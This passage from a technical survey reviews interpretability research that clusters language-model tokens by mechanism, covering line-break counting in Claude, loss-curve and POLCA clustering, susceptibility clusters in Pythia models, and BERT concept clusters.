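Marks and colleagues concluded that each of their two example clusters is a union of distinct mechanisms. The evidence supports this better for the "to" cluster than for the number cluster. In the number circuit, induction supplies the number that succession then increments, so the two could equally well be successive steps of one mechanism. In the "to" cluster, a sentence can use either mechanism without the other. Someone reading the "to" snippets would correctly see a single pattern but would be wrong to infer a single mechanism.

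The diagrams may omit some routes. Mueller also warns that these methods tend to miss causes when any one of several would be enough to produce the effect, because removing just one changes little. Such redundancy may be common among tokens that pass a low-loss filter.

### How a model finds the end of a line

Gurnee and colleagues made their own line-breaking dataset by stripping the line breaks from varied prose and rewrapping it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku assigned a high probability to breaks in the right places at every width.

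In the example about the element with atomic number 13, the last line has 42 characters and the limit is 50, so 8 remain. The expected continuation is a space, "aluminum" and a full stop, which takes 10 characters. None of these character counts appears in the input.

Each token's vector contains information about the token's length. Five attention heads in the first layer do most of the counting of characters since the last line break. Each head attends to that break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens, so the strength of its attention to the break indicates how many tokens have passed. Its output amounts to that number times an average token length of about four characters, with a correction if the recent tokens were longer or shorter than average. The heads shift their attention at different distances from the break, and the sum of their outputs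 tracks the true count with an R² of 0.93 (1 would be perfect). Adding heads from the second layer raises this to 0.97.

To study how the model stores the count, Gurnee and colleagues averaged its activations for each value from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variance. They argue that a curve is a good compromise between two alternatives. Placing 150 well-separated values on a straight line would require some very long vectors, and giving each value its own direction would take up 150 dimensions. On a curve in six dimensions, neighbouring counts have similar vectors and distant counts remain distinguishable.

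The model compares the current line's character count with the width of earlier lines, which it stores at the line-break tokens on a similar curve. Where an attention head attends depends on the product of vectors from two positions, which is large when they point the same way. Because the count and width lie on curves, a head can rotate one so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. If they lay on a straight line, the product would grow with both and have no peak where they match. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this rotation, which they call boundary heads. A boundary head attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several with different offsets can together cover the whole range.

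Late in the network, the number of characters left in the line and the length of the likely next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, a boundary of this kind scored 0.91 at telling line breaks from other tokens, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the aluminum example, the most influential feature takes its two largest inputs from a feature that predicts "aluminum" and one that detects the approaching end of the line. It raises the probability of a line break and lowers that of "aluminum".

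### Changing the count, and disrupting it

The model would not have to use any of these curves just because researchers can find them, so Gurnee and colleagues changed the count directly. At the end of the aluminum example they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different one:

a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Here μ_c is the average activation at count c. They made the change at the last two tokens, in three neighbouring early layers. Changing only the six dimensions of the count altered whether the model broke the line. A similar substitution for the number of characters remaining also changed the prediction. In the ablation described earlier, removing the count hurt almost nothing except the model's ability to predict line breaks. Together, these results are strong evidence that the model uses the count to predict line breaks.

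Gurnee and colleagues also induced errors in the model's line-break predictions. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend from one line break to the previous one, attend instead to the string "@@" when it is present. In the output of git, a program that tracks changes to code, "@@" marks a place where it could make sense to restart the count. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line lengths disrupted the prediction of a line break, which originally had a probability of 0.79. They tried 180 two-character strings, and most had only a moderate effect. The few that severely disrupted the prediction mostly came from code or served as delimiters, such as ">>" and "||". The disruption tended to be larger when the counting heads attended more to the string.

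The model made the same error when asked directly to compare the lengths of two lines. The error depended on the text after the "@@", as expected if the count restarts there. These heads therefore operate on both wrapped prose and code listings, which a clustering could easily place in separate groups.

Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles several plausible next words of different lengths.

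### From Claude back to Pythia

None of this work involved Pythia-70M. The closest evidence about that model comes from T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), which repeats parts of the study on open models. The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model's top prediction contained a line break where one belonged. At every layer, they also fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates the character count from the activations.

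| Model | Line breaks predicted | R² of the best probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.3 to 19.7%, depending on size | 0.363 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 |

Both Pythia models contain a usable count, and their averages also lie mostly in a few dimensions. The smaller model predicts far fewer line breaks although its count is no harder to read, so the models probably differ in later steps, such as comparing the count with the width or guessing the next word. A probe shows only that information is present, but *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) adds a causal test. Removing the count from layer 5 increased line-breaking errors, especially for wide lines, while removing a random part of the activations did not.

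If Pythia-160m misses almost two thirds of the breaks, Pythia-70M presumably isn't very good at them either. But the line breaks in Michaud and colleagues' cluster all passed a filter that required a probability above 0.9, so they may be unusually easy. A cruder method than Claude's might be enough for them.

GPT-2 does worst in the table even though its largest version is far bigger than Pythia-410m. T-Tech attributes this to the amount of formatted text in the training data. The ability seems to depend on training on many wrapped lines, and the Pile evidently contains enough of them. A surface pattern can therefore come from the text and still have its own mechanism in the model, because training on that text builds the mechanism.

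### How researchers chose what to open

Line breaking and number sequences show that a cluster with a formatting label can involve several steps of computation. They are poor evidence about the hundreds of other clusters, because researchers did not choose them at random. Michaud later called the published examples cherry-picked, and Cao and colleagues chose groups they found interesting. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying behaviours that a model performs consistently well, because these are more likely to have clear mechanisms. Choosing behaviours this way helps researchers find mechanisms, but it biases estimates of how common those mechanisms are.

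The remaining clusters are not necessarily shallow either. Early in their project, Gurnee and colleagues had dozens of features that all seemed vaguely related to line breaks. Reading examples did not reveal how the features differed, but tests on artificial text did. One family of features represented how much room was left when a line ended early. This helps predict the next word, which must have been too long to fit in that space. A person labelling the same features from snippets would probably have written only "newline".

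Marks and colleagues published thousands of clusters with their circuits, nearly all of them unlabelled. Annotating a random sample would give a better estimate of how often a plain label hides a mechanism like the one for line breaks than more hand-picked examples would.

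## Clustering losses over the course of training

QDG compares tokens using a model that has finished training, but researchers can also compare how each token's loss changed along the way. Developers often save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. Running the same text through every checkpoint gives each token a loss curve, which is its loss at each checkpoint in order. If a model learns to close brackets around step 3,000, the loss should fall around then on every token that needs the skill. Tokens whose losses fall at the same times may therefore depend on the same skill, and an algorithm can group them without using their text.

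Loss curves have one advantage over gradients because they don't inherently encode which token comes next. A comma and a surname can have identical loss curves, so in principle the curves are better suited to identifying a skill like induction.

### Five skills with the same two answers

*Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) tried the idea on an artificial puzzle called LEGO. Each puzzle sets the first of five variables to 0 or 1 and defines each of the others as equal or opposite to the one before it. The definitions come in scrambled order, and the model must give the value of one variable. Chen and colleagues counted each position in the chain as a separate skill, since the fifth variable takes more steps to work out than the second.

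K-means sorted 500 puzzles, 100 for each of five skills, into five groups. Random sorting would put about 20 per cent in the right group.

| What represented each puzzle | Correctly grouped |
|---|---|
| Vector from Sentence-BERT, a separate model that represents whole sentences | 23.9% |
| Last token's vector, before training on the puzzles | 24.8% |
| Average of all tokens' vectors, before training on the puzzles | 25.2% |
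| Last token's vector, after training on the puzzles | 38.4% |
| Losses collected over ten training runs | 61.0% |

Chen and colleagues knew the right grouping in advance, as Michaud and colleagues did in their parity problem. The puzzles also offer few surface patterns to group by. They share one format and every answer is 0 or 1, so a method that sorted samples by their next token would do badly.

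The experimental setup helped the winning method considerably, though. Each puzzle's vector consisted of 1,200 losses, from 120 checkpoints in each of ten runs, and each run used a random mixture of the five skills. A model trained on many third-variable puzzles would probably learn that skill early, so varying the mixture can separate skills that the model would otherwise learn together. But Chen and colleagues could vary the mixture only because they already knew the skills. Someone studying one large model trained on ordinary text has no skill labels and only one run, so 61 per cent is probably optimistic for that case.

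Even so, the method put 39 per cent of the puzzles in the wrong group. One possible reason is that some runs never learned some skills, and skills that a model has not learned have much the same flat loss curve. When Chen and colleagues trained on an unbalanced random mixture in a separate experiment, the model mastered only the first variable. Its average losses on the other four were between 0.67 and 0.69, close to the 0.69 expected from guessing between two answers.

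### How much a loss curve can distinguish

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, measured how much loss curves differ in realistic training. They followed individual tokens while a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books, mathematics and code. A typical token's loss stays high for a while, drops over a short stretch and then levels off. They fitted each curve with

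ℓ(t) ≈ ℓ_end + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

where t is the training step and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The size of the drop is Δ, its sharpness is λ, and τ is the learning time, the step at the middle of the drop.

Across seven kinds of text, the median size of the drop in loss stayed within 5 per cent of the overall median, and the median sharpness within 16 per cent. When Wang and colleagues aligned the drops by learning time, the average shape was almost identical for all seven. This suggests that most of the usable information in a loss curve is in a single number, the learning time, although individual tokens surely vary more than these medians and averages.

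When a model learns to predict a token depends on more than the skill involved. Wang and colleagues found that models learn frequent tokens earlier than rare ones, and tokens that need a short context earlier than those that need a long one. Clustering loss curves could therefore sort tokens by how common and how local their patterns are. A model with hundreds of skills would also have to learn many of them at nearly the same time, so the loss curves for their tokens would look alike.

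There is good evidence that related skills develop together. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 human-named tasks, such as forming a plural or translating a word, through the training of models from four families. The models learned the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models. Tasks that a model represented similarly also tended to improve at similar times. Liu and colleagues used this to predict much of the learning curve of a combined task, such as translating a word and then reversing its letters, without testing the model on that task during training.

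These results support the inference that skills with a shared mechanism are learned at the same time. Clustering relies on the reverse inference, that skills learned at the same time share a mechanism, which can fail when the timing is a coincidence. Some cases fall between a shared mechanism and a coincidence. In *In-Context Algebra* (2025), models learn to copy facts from the prompt during a sharp drop in the loss. The abilities to recognise an identity element and to find an answer by elimination then appear together, without another sharp drop. The proposed explanation is that these two abilities rely on mechanisms with similar functions. A cluster that merged them would reflect something real about the model but hide a distinction that people can easily draw.

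Tokens that need several skills cause a different problem. Predicting the line break before "aluminum" requires both counting characters and guessing the next word. If a model learned to count long before it learned the chemistry, most of the drop in loss might come when it learned the chemistry, and the curve would barely reflect the counting. Wang and colleagues similarly assume in their theoretical account that a token's learning time is that of the last regularity it needs. If each skill helps a little on its own, as with Michaud and colleagues' polygenic tokens, the curve is a sum of several drops and can look like steady improvement.

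A model can even learn part of a skill without any change in the loss, so the loss curve doesn't show when it learned that part. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found intermediate steps of a computation inside models before the loss on the task began to fall. Disabling individual steps showed that the models needed them for the task.

### Splitting the loss by direction

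In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) try to separate skills that a single loss curve combines. Training moves a model through a space with one dimension for each weight. They split each movement into parts along selected directions and estimate how much each part changed the loss on a token. If a model learns two skills at the same time by moving in different directions, the tokens that depend on those skills can have the same overall loss curve but different curves for the individual directions.

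They call the method POLCA, for projection oriented loss change allocation. It works as follows:

1. At regular intervals in training, find the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply. This is the leading eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Each new direction must be at right angles to those already chosen.
2. For each token, direction b and pair of successive checkpoints, estimate the change in loss that came from movement along b.
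3. Add up these changes over time, which gives each token one curve per direction, called its projected loss.
4. Discard directions along which the average projected loss does not fall. For each remaining direction, also discard the tokens whose own projected loss rises.
5. Cluster the remaining curves separately for each direction with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups and leaves outliers unassigned.

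The estimate in the second step is

change along b ≈ (b · g)(b · Δw) + ½ h (b · Δw)²

Here g is the gradient of the loss on that token, Δw is the change in the weights between the two checkpoints, and h is the curvature of the token's loss along b. Computing h exactly for every token would take too long, so Kangaslahti and colleagues approximate it from the change in the token's gradient. The second term mattered little.

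A token can belong to a different cluster along each direction, so POLCA avoids QDG's assumption that each token depends on one skill. But it loses the main advantage of plain loss curves. All tokens share the same weights, so the movement b · Δw is the same for every token, and in the first term tokens can differ only through b · g, the component of their gradient along b. A split curve is therefore close to a history of the token's gradient in one direction, and it again includes the gradient's trace of the next token. Kangaslahti and colleagues do not discuss this consequence.

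Plain loss curves also contain some information about gradients. Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *SmallToLarge (S2L)*, clustered the loss curves of whole training examples, including 262,040 mathematics exercises, to choose a smaller and more varied training set. They proved that, under certain assumptions, examples with similar loss curves have similar gradients, but their bound on the difference between two gradients includes a term that remains even if the curves are identical. Two very different gradients can produce the same change in loss, because a small step changes the loss according to the gradient's component along that step.

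### Carrying a digit

Like Chen and colleagues, Kangaslahti and colleagues began with a problem whose skills they knew. Their workshop paper *Loss in the Crowd* (2024) had already tested POLCA on arithmetic. They trained a three-layer model with about 9.5 million weights to add two three-digit numbers and write the sum as four digits. They recorded losses every 20 steps for 1,250 additions, or 5,000 output tokens. They used 50 directions, one from every 200 steps of training.

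Each output digit has two labels, its position and whether it receives a carry. In 907 + 526 = 1433, the ones add up to 13, so the tens digit receives a carry. With that carry, the tens add up to 3, so the hundreds digit does not receive one. The hundreds add up to 14, so the thousands digit receives a carry.

Whole loss curves largely separated the digits by position, because the model learned the positions at different times, but they failed to separate digits with a carry from digits without one. The table gives the highest share of carries that each method achieved in any cluster:

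| What the algorithm clustered | Highest share of carries |
|---|---|
| Whole loss curves | 0.51 |
| Changes in loss between checkpoints | 0.52 |
| Loss changes split by individual weights | 0.79 |
| POLCA curves along random directions | 0.90 |
| POLCA curves along the directions of sharpest curvature | 0.97 |

If all digits in the numbers being added are equally likely, about 47 per cent of tens and hundreds digits receive a carry, so 0.51 is barely better than chance. The best POLCA cluster was 97 per cent carries and contained 74 per cent of all the carries that the algorithm did not set aside as outliers.

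Here, clustering clearly found something deeper than a surface pattern. A tens or hundreds digit that receives a carry can be any digit from 0 to 9, so neither the next token nor its position defines the group. The thousands digit, however, is 1 with a carry and 0 without. When computing these scores, Kangaslahti and colleagues excluded clusters whose carries came largely from that position.

POLCA's margin over clustering whole loss curves is probably somewhat inflated. Clustering whole curves produced two clusters, while POLCA's best score came from clusters along dozens of directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose the algorithm's settings and the type of direction partly because they worked well on this task. These choices can't explain the whole gap, since POLCA's third-best cluster still scored 0.90.

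If carrying corresponded to one special direction in weight space, random directions should rarely have found it. Their success suggests that much of POLCA's advantage comes from using gradients at all. The directions of sharpest curvature were still better at picking out late changes. Along them, 36 per cent of clusters had their sharpest acceleration after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, compared with 3 per cent along random directions.

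### Grammar in Wikipedia

For ordinary text, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million weights on about 115 million tokens of English Wikipedia. They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and used 30 directions to follow 12,600 tokens that the model had not trained on.

Clustering the whole loss curves gave two groups. One contained padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a fixed length. The other contained nouns made of several tokens, where the model has to continue a word or name that has already begun. This simple skill was the only one that clustering the whole curves revealed.

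The split curves gave more. Of the 30 directions, Kangaslahti and colleagues dropped four because the average projected loss rose, and 22 of the other 26 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical label. They published examples from six directions, with 16 clusters in all. Judged by their labels, these fall roughly into three kinds:

| What the label depends on | Clusters | Number |
|---|---|---|
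| Format, punctuation or a particular token | padding (twice); repeated line break (three times); "of"; comma after a parenthetical phrase; punctuation after a noun phrase; any token after a comma | 9 |
| Word class or place in the sentence | noun in a noun phrase; token after a proper noun; certain short words after the first clause; verb or noun in the opening phrase; phrase after a comma that does not rename a noun | 5 |
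| Partly on meaning | phrase that renames the noun before it; foreign-language name | 2 |

At least nine of the 16 clusters are surface patterns, five more have very general grammatical descriptions, and none matches a task such as translation or answering a question. Some of the gain over clustering whole curves is repetition, since the line-break cluster appears along three of the six directions.

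The strongest evidence that a cluster captures more than surface token patterns comes from phrases that rename a noun, as in "a diaeresis, a type of diacritic". Along one direction, their projected loss changed in the opposite way from that of other phrases after a comma, such as items in a list. If the cluster's label is right, the direction separates two uses of a comma that the preceding token alone can't distinguish. But the label describes the cluster only loosely, because one of the most central examples is a subtitle after a colon.

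The labelling also favoured simple patterns. A program tagged each token and the three before it by part of speech, and accepted a label only if one or two tags covered 70 per cent of the cluster. Kangaslahti and colleagues then refined the labels by reading the ten most central examples. They acknowledge that this method misses many skills people could recognise, and that the directions they discarded probably contain some.

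The algorithm could not form a cluster of fewer than 300 tokens, so better labels would not have helped with rare skills. Filtering left an average of about 5,900 tokens per direction, so a pattern had to cover about one in twenty of them to form a cluster. Commas, line breaks and nouns are common enough in Wikipedia to do this, but most tasks that people have names for are not.

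## 510 clusters of token responses in Pythia-14M

Gordon and colleagues published the labels of all 510 clusters they found in Pythia-14M, a model about a fifth the size of Pythia-70M, so readers don't have to rely on selected examples. They compared tokens by susceptibility. This measures how strongly each part of the model responds when one token in its context gets slightly more weight in the training data.

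### Measuring the response

In principle, a researcher could measure this response by retraining the model with the extra weight and looking for changes. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, showed that a covariance gives the same information for small changes, without any retraining:

χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ(x, y) − L(w)]

Here C is a component of the model, such as an attention head, ℓ(x, y) is the loss on the token, and L is the average loss over all text. φ_C is the increase in L when only the weights in C change. The covariance is taken over many small random changes to the trained weights, among which large increases in L are rare. Once the values are centred, a negative χ means changes to C that hurt the model overall also tend to hurt this prediction, so C probably helps the model make it. A positive χ suggests C hinders it.

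Baker and colleagues tested the measure on a two-layer model with 3 million weights. The same next token could have a positive value in one context and a negative value in another, and the values were almost uncorrelated with the token's loss. The measure therefore reflects more than which token came next or how well the model predicted it. The strongest pattern was still shallow, separating the ends of words from spaces and the starts of words. It accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. The next pattern, which accounted for less than 2 per cent, identified the heads that perform induction and appeared in all four models they trained.

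### From 780,000 tokens to 510 clusters

Gordon and colleagues took 60,000 tokens from each of 13 parts of the Pile, including code, court opinions, patents, emails and generated mathematics problems. They did not restrict the sample to tokens that the model predicts well. Such a low-loss filter may explain surface patterns in Michaud and colleagues' clusters, but it can't explain any that appear here.

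Each token became a list of 32 susceptibilities, one for each component. A single pattern accounted for 71 per cent of the variance in these lists, mostly because the components tend to respond alike. Gordon and colleagues removed this shared response by subtracting each token's average, then linked every token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer pairs. They wanted sets of tokens with low conductance:

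conductance of S = (weight of the links that leave S) / (weight of each member's links, added over all members of S)

If the members' links add up to 1,000 and links worth 200 leave the set, its conductance is 0.2. The search works as follows:

1. Pick a random token that the search has not yet dealt with.
2. Rank the tokens around it by how often a random walk along the links visits them, if the walk keeps returning to its starting point. This typically reaches about 10,000 tokens.
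3. Working down the ranking, find the cut-off that gives the set with the lowest conductance.
4. If the set contains more than 99 per cent of the ranked tokens, treat it as part of the dense main body of the data and put all of them aside. If it has fewer than 20 members, drop the starting token. Otherwise, record a cluster.
5. Repeat until fewer than 0.1 per cent of the tokens remain.

The 510 clusters have 976 members on average and together hold about 64 per cent of the sample. The other 36 per cent, some 280,000 tokens, have no label.

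This procedure can find much rarer patterns than the loss-curve clustering of Wikipedia text, where a pattern had to cover about one token in twenty. Here, a cluster needs only 20 of the 780,000 tokens, or one in 39,000. If few clusters match human-named tasks, the minimum cluster size is unlikely to be the reason.

### What the list contains

Gordon and colleagues sorted the clusters into five named categories and left the rest uncategorised. The shares below are approximate and come from counting the published labels:

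| Category | Share of clusters | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 27% | "been" after "has", "have" or "had"; "his" or "he" after a reference to a man |
| Mathematics | 22% | the exponent 2; the dollar sign that opens a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language |
| Formatting | 20% | an indent of eight spaces; the full stop after "U.S" |
| Code | 12% | an opening brace; "class" inside an HTML tag |
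| Bigrams (fixed phrases) | 7% | "States" after "United"; "think" after "I" |
| Other | 11% | "term" after "long-"; names of months |

Around two thirds of the labels name one next token, so most clusters are single-token clusters. The next tokens in a cluster also tend to vary little. Their entropy, a measure of variety, averages 1.23, about the same as for two or three equally common tokens.

The labels describe the clusters fairly well. Gordon and colleagues checked 30 members from each of 12 clusters, leaving out those they could not judge, and in seven clusters more than 90 per cent fitted the theme. The lowest score was 56 per cent, for capital letters in names. However, the themes used for scoring were sometimes broader than the descriptions in the full list. The list describes one cluster as the content of closing HTML tags, such as the "a" in `</a>`. Four of its 30 sampled members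 were the letter "b" in citation codes like `[@b18`, and they counted as fitting because the scoring theme included citations.

Gordon and colleagues name 18 clusters as relatively high-level, including superlative adjectives, modal verbs and words such as "thus" and "therefore", but they concede that even their most abstract examples are "still quite low-level". None is a task like translation or finding the indirect object. One cluster comes close to a task that people would name, because it contains the answers "True" and "False" to generated mathematics problems, such as whether a number is composite. But it contains both answers, so the common feature of its members is a question that calls for one of two words. Choosing the correct word would be a different skill, and nothing about the cluster suggests that Pythia-14M has it.

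The list also shows that a per-token method splits what a person might call one skill into several clusters, with no single cluster for the whole. Writing one HTML element involves separate clusters for the opening angle bracket, the tag's name, its attributes, the equals sign after an attribute, the closing bracket and the parts of the closing tag. Gordon and colleagues describe similar sequences of clusters for blocks of code, multiple-choice questions and LaTeX formulas. They note that in HTML and code, the clusters mostly concern form rather than content.

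### Function and token identity

If the clusters reflected only the identity of the next token, then each token would always be in the same cluster and different tokens would never share one. Gordon and colleagues show that neither holds. Several tokens fall into different clusters depending on their use:

| Next token | Use in one cluster | Use in another |
|---|---|---|
| `*` | multiplication | marking italics |
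| `(` | opening the argument of a function, as in f(x) | opening an answer option, as in (a) |
| `.` | decimal point | end of a sentence |
| `00` | minutes in a time | a byte in hexadecimal code |

Different tokens can also share a cluster. One cluster contains modal verbs such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject, and another contains the variable names h, u, y, o and w after a multiplication sign. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the model separates tokens by function and treats those variable names as equivalent.

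The evidence rules out sorting by next token alone, but the clusters don't require much abstraction. The preceding few characters are enough to tell most of these uses apart. The bracket in f(x) follows the name of a function, while the bracket in (a) follows a question mark or a space. A model that had learned only which short sequences are common could make the same distinctions. Opening and closing quotation marks, which also fall into separate clusters, could be harder to tell apart because they can look identical. But an opening mark usually follows a space, which the tokenizer joins to the mark, so the two marks are often different tokens.

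The clusters also separate tokens that serve the same function. After a multiplication sign in the generated problems, s and t share one cluster, z has another, and h, u, y, o and w share a third. If the model treated all variable names as equivalent in that position, clustering by function should have put them together. Exponents are also split, with one cluster containing only 2, another only 3, and another 4 to 7.

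Some clusters share both a token and its role. Three consist of the article "an", two of "States" after "United", and two of "with" after "associated". The model may respond differently to cases that share a label, as happened with the line-break features in Gurnee and colleagues' work. The search may also have split one group by starting from different places within it. The number 510 is therefore a count of dense regions in the data and not a reliable count of the functions the model has learned.

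A control experiment supports the claim that the measure is sensitive to how tokens are used. Gordon and colleagues repeated the analysis with plain Gaussian noise in the weights, so changes that badly damage the model were no longer rare. They found 288 clusters, with fewer members and less varied tokens, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer separated. The tokens were the same in both analyses, so differences in spelling can't fully explain why the quotation marks separated in the original.

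### Thirteen sources in equal amounts

About 120 of the 510 labels, nearly a quarter, mention `dm_mathematics`, a collection of problems that a program generates from templates. This source supplied only one thirteenth of the tokens. Its problems begin with words like "Let", "Suppose" or "Calculate" and then repeat a few fixed layouts. Thousands of near-identical contexts should produce near-identical susceptibilities, and the clustering groups tokens whose susceptibilities are similar.

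Email has a similar effect. One of the 13 sources is the email archive of Enron, a bankrupt energy company, whose internal addresses contain strings such as `/HOU/ECT@ECT`. Eight clusters consist of pieces of these addresses or the punctuation around them, including separate clusters for "enron", "Enron" and "ENRON" after an @ sign. Two more come from calls to functions named DSP16 in computer code, and few people would count any of these ten clusters as a language model's skill.

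Equal sampling gives small, repetitive sources as many tokens as large, varied ones, which affects how many of the model's responses become clusters. The responses themselves come from training. Pythia-14M was trained on the Pile in its original proportions and evidently learned something about Enron's addresses. A sample in those proportions would probably yield fewer clusters of mathematics templates and email addresses. Gordon and colleagues report no such comparison, so the shares in the table above describe this sample, not the model's skills in general.

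Templates do not account for all the clusters. The largest category is grammar, and many of its clusters draw on several sources. Nearly 400 of the 510 clusters do not have `dm_mathematics` in their labels, and most of these are about particular words, punctuation or layout.

### Patterns that are already in the text

Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters with a theory that starts from the text rather than from a model. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, treat a language as a table with a column for every context and a row for every next token. Each entry is the probability of that token in that context. Singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, rewrites the table as a sum of simpler tables called modes. Each mode pairs a weighted list of contexts with a weighted list of next tokens, and its singular value measures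 its strength.

If a context always leads to the same token, and that token never follows anything else, the pair forms a mode by itself, with a strength equal to the square root of the context's frequency. Common fixed phrases should therefore produce strong modes, which fits the many bigrams among the clusters.

Gordon and colleagues work through a slightly richer case, in which a sentence has just ended and either a capitalised word or a line break comes next. There are three equally common contexts:

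| Next token | Context A | Context B | Context C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised word | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Line break | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The table has two modes. The stronger one, with a singular value of 0.71, gives equal weight to both continuations and to all three contexts, so it represents the fact that one of the two continuations comes next. The weaker one, with a singular value of 0.58, contrasts capitalised words with line breaks. Contexts A and B have opposite weights in it, and C has zero weight because it favours neither continuation.

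When Chen and Murfet computed modes from the Pile itself, they found patterns involving punctuation, line breaks and "to" before a verb. All of these also appear as clusters in Pythia models, and the "to" pattern matches one of the two clusters that Marks and colleagues annotated. Chen and Murfet note that the modes also depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. So text and a tokenizer can produce several of the patterns found by clustering a model's responses, without any neural network.

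The link to susceptibilities is a formula for the whole list of a token's responses:

χ(x, y) = Σ s_αβ(x, y) χ_αβ − χ̄

The number s_αβ measures how well the context fits mode α and the next token fits mode β, and depends only on the text. The vector χ_αβ contains the components' responses to that pair of modes, and χ̄ is the same for all tokens. The formula follows from writing the token's loss as a sum over modes, because the covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances.

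If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, their s values are similar, and so are their susceptibilities. They form a visible cluster if the model also responds strongly to the mode they share. If two tokens differ only in a mode to which the model does not respond, they are close together however different they look to a reader. On this account, a cluster is a strong pattern in the corpus to which the model has learned to respond. The corpus may largely determine the boundaries between clusters, while the model determines which of those boundaries show up.

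The theory also suggests why human-named tasks are scarce. The tokens of a translation are varied and follow many different contexts, so they would be spread over many weak modes. By contrast, a closing bracket or "States" after "United" is the single continuation of a narrow set of contexts.

But the formula is an identity, so it holds whether or not clusters correspond to modes. The explanation works only if one or a few modes dominate the tokens in each cluster. Gordon and colleagues call it a candidate explanation because measuring the modes of long contexts would require the true probability of every continuation, which nobody knows. The evidence so far is that the clusters resemble the modes of short contexts.

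### The match with sparse autoencoders

Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features that other researchers had extracted from Pythia-70M with sparse autoencoders. For up to 30 members of each cluster, they ran Pythia-70M on the surrounding 60 or so tokens. A feature matched the cluster if, for at least 80 per cent of these members, its activation at the member token was in the top tenth for the passage and above a small minimum. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8 per cent) had a match. Nearly all the matching features were active on less than 5 per cent of tokens from other clusters.

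Single-token clusters pass the test most easily because it measures the feature's activation at the position of the next token, where that token is already part of the input. A feature that only detects the word "States" would match the cluster of "States" after "United", even though it plays no part in predicting the word. In the published table, about 85 per cent of the bigram clusters have a match, compared with three of the 18 that Gordon and colleagues list as higher-level. The two methods' results agree mainly on particular tokens and much less on broader categories such as modal verbs or variable names.

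### Larger models

To test whether the clusters are peculiar to a very small model, Gordon and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the same tokens in five larger Pythia models and measured the conductance of the original 510 clusters in each. The clusters' conductance was well below 1 in all five, including the largest, with 1.4 billion weights, whereas random sets of tokens had a conductance of about 1. The clusters therefore stay together even in a model a hundred times larger. Random sets are a weak baseline, however. Because the members of most clusters share a next token, a harder test would compare the clusters with random sets that also share one.

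Clustering each larger model from scratch gave fewer clusters:

| Model | Clusters | Relative to Pythia-14M | Components measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 510 | 100% | 32 |
| Pythia-31M | 358 | 70% | 56 |
| Pythia-70M | 254 | 50% | 56 |
| Pythia-160M | 311 | 61% | 158 |
| Pythia-410M | 241 | 47% | 410 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 249 | 49% | 410 |

Gordon and colleagues offer three possible reasons why larger models have fewer clusters. Random changes explore the weights of a large model less thoroughly, distances between long lists of numbers are noisier, and a model that responds to more modes may have less distinct clusters. Longer lists can't be the only cause, because Pythia-70M has over a hundred fewer clusters than Pythia-31M even though their lists are the same length. Less thorough exploration is a plausible cause, because every model got the same 400 sampled settings of its weights,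 although the largest has a hundred times as many weights as the smallest.

The third reason would be the most interesting, because it would mean that the surface clusters disappear as a model learns more. But Gordon and colleagues report that most of the patterns in the larger models had already appeared in Pythia-14M, whereas one might expect deeper patterns to appear among the remaining clusters if the surface ones were disappearing.

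## Activations read token by token and passage by passage

Gradients, split loss curves and susceptibilities all depend on the next token, and this alone makes samples with the same next token more similar. The activation vector at a position does not depend on what follows it, so activations lack this source of surface patterns. Clusters of activations could still show surface patterns, because the vector also has to represent the token at its own position.

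### Clusters of words in BERT

An early set of such clusters comes from BERT, a 2018 model that learned to fill in missing words. BERT's vector for a word reflects the words on both sides of it. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022), Dalvi, Khan and colleagues clustered these vectors to find out how the model groups words without predefined categories.

They took 250,000 sentences of news, about 5 million tokens. Their algorithm starts with every word in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters. It needs about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 vectors, so they cut the sample to about 210,000 tokens by dropping words that occurred only once, words that occurred more than ten times, and all closed-class words, such as articles and prepositions. They then made 1,000 clusters in each layer.

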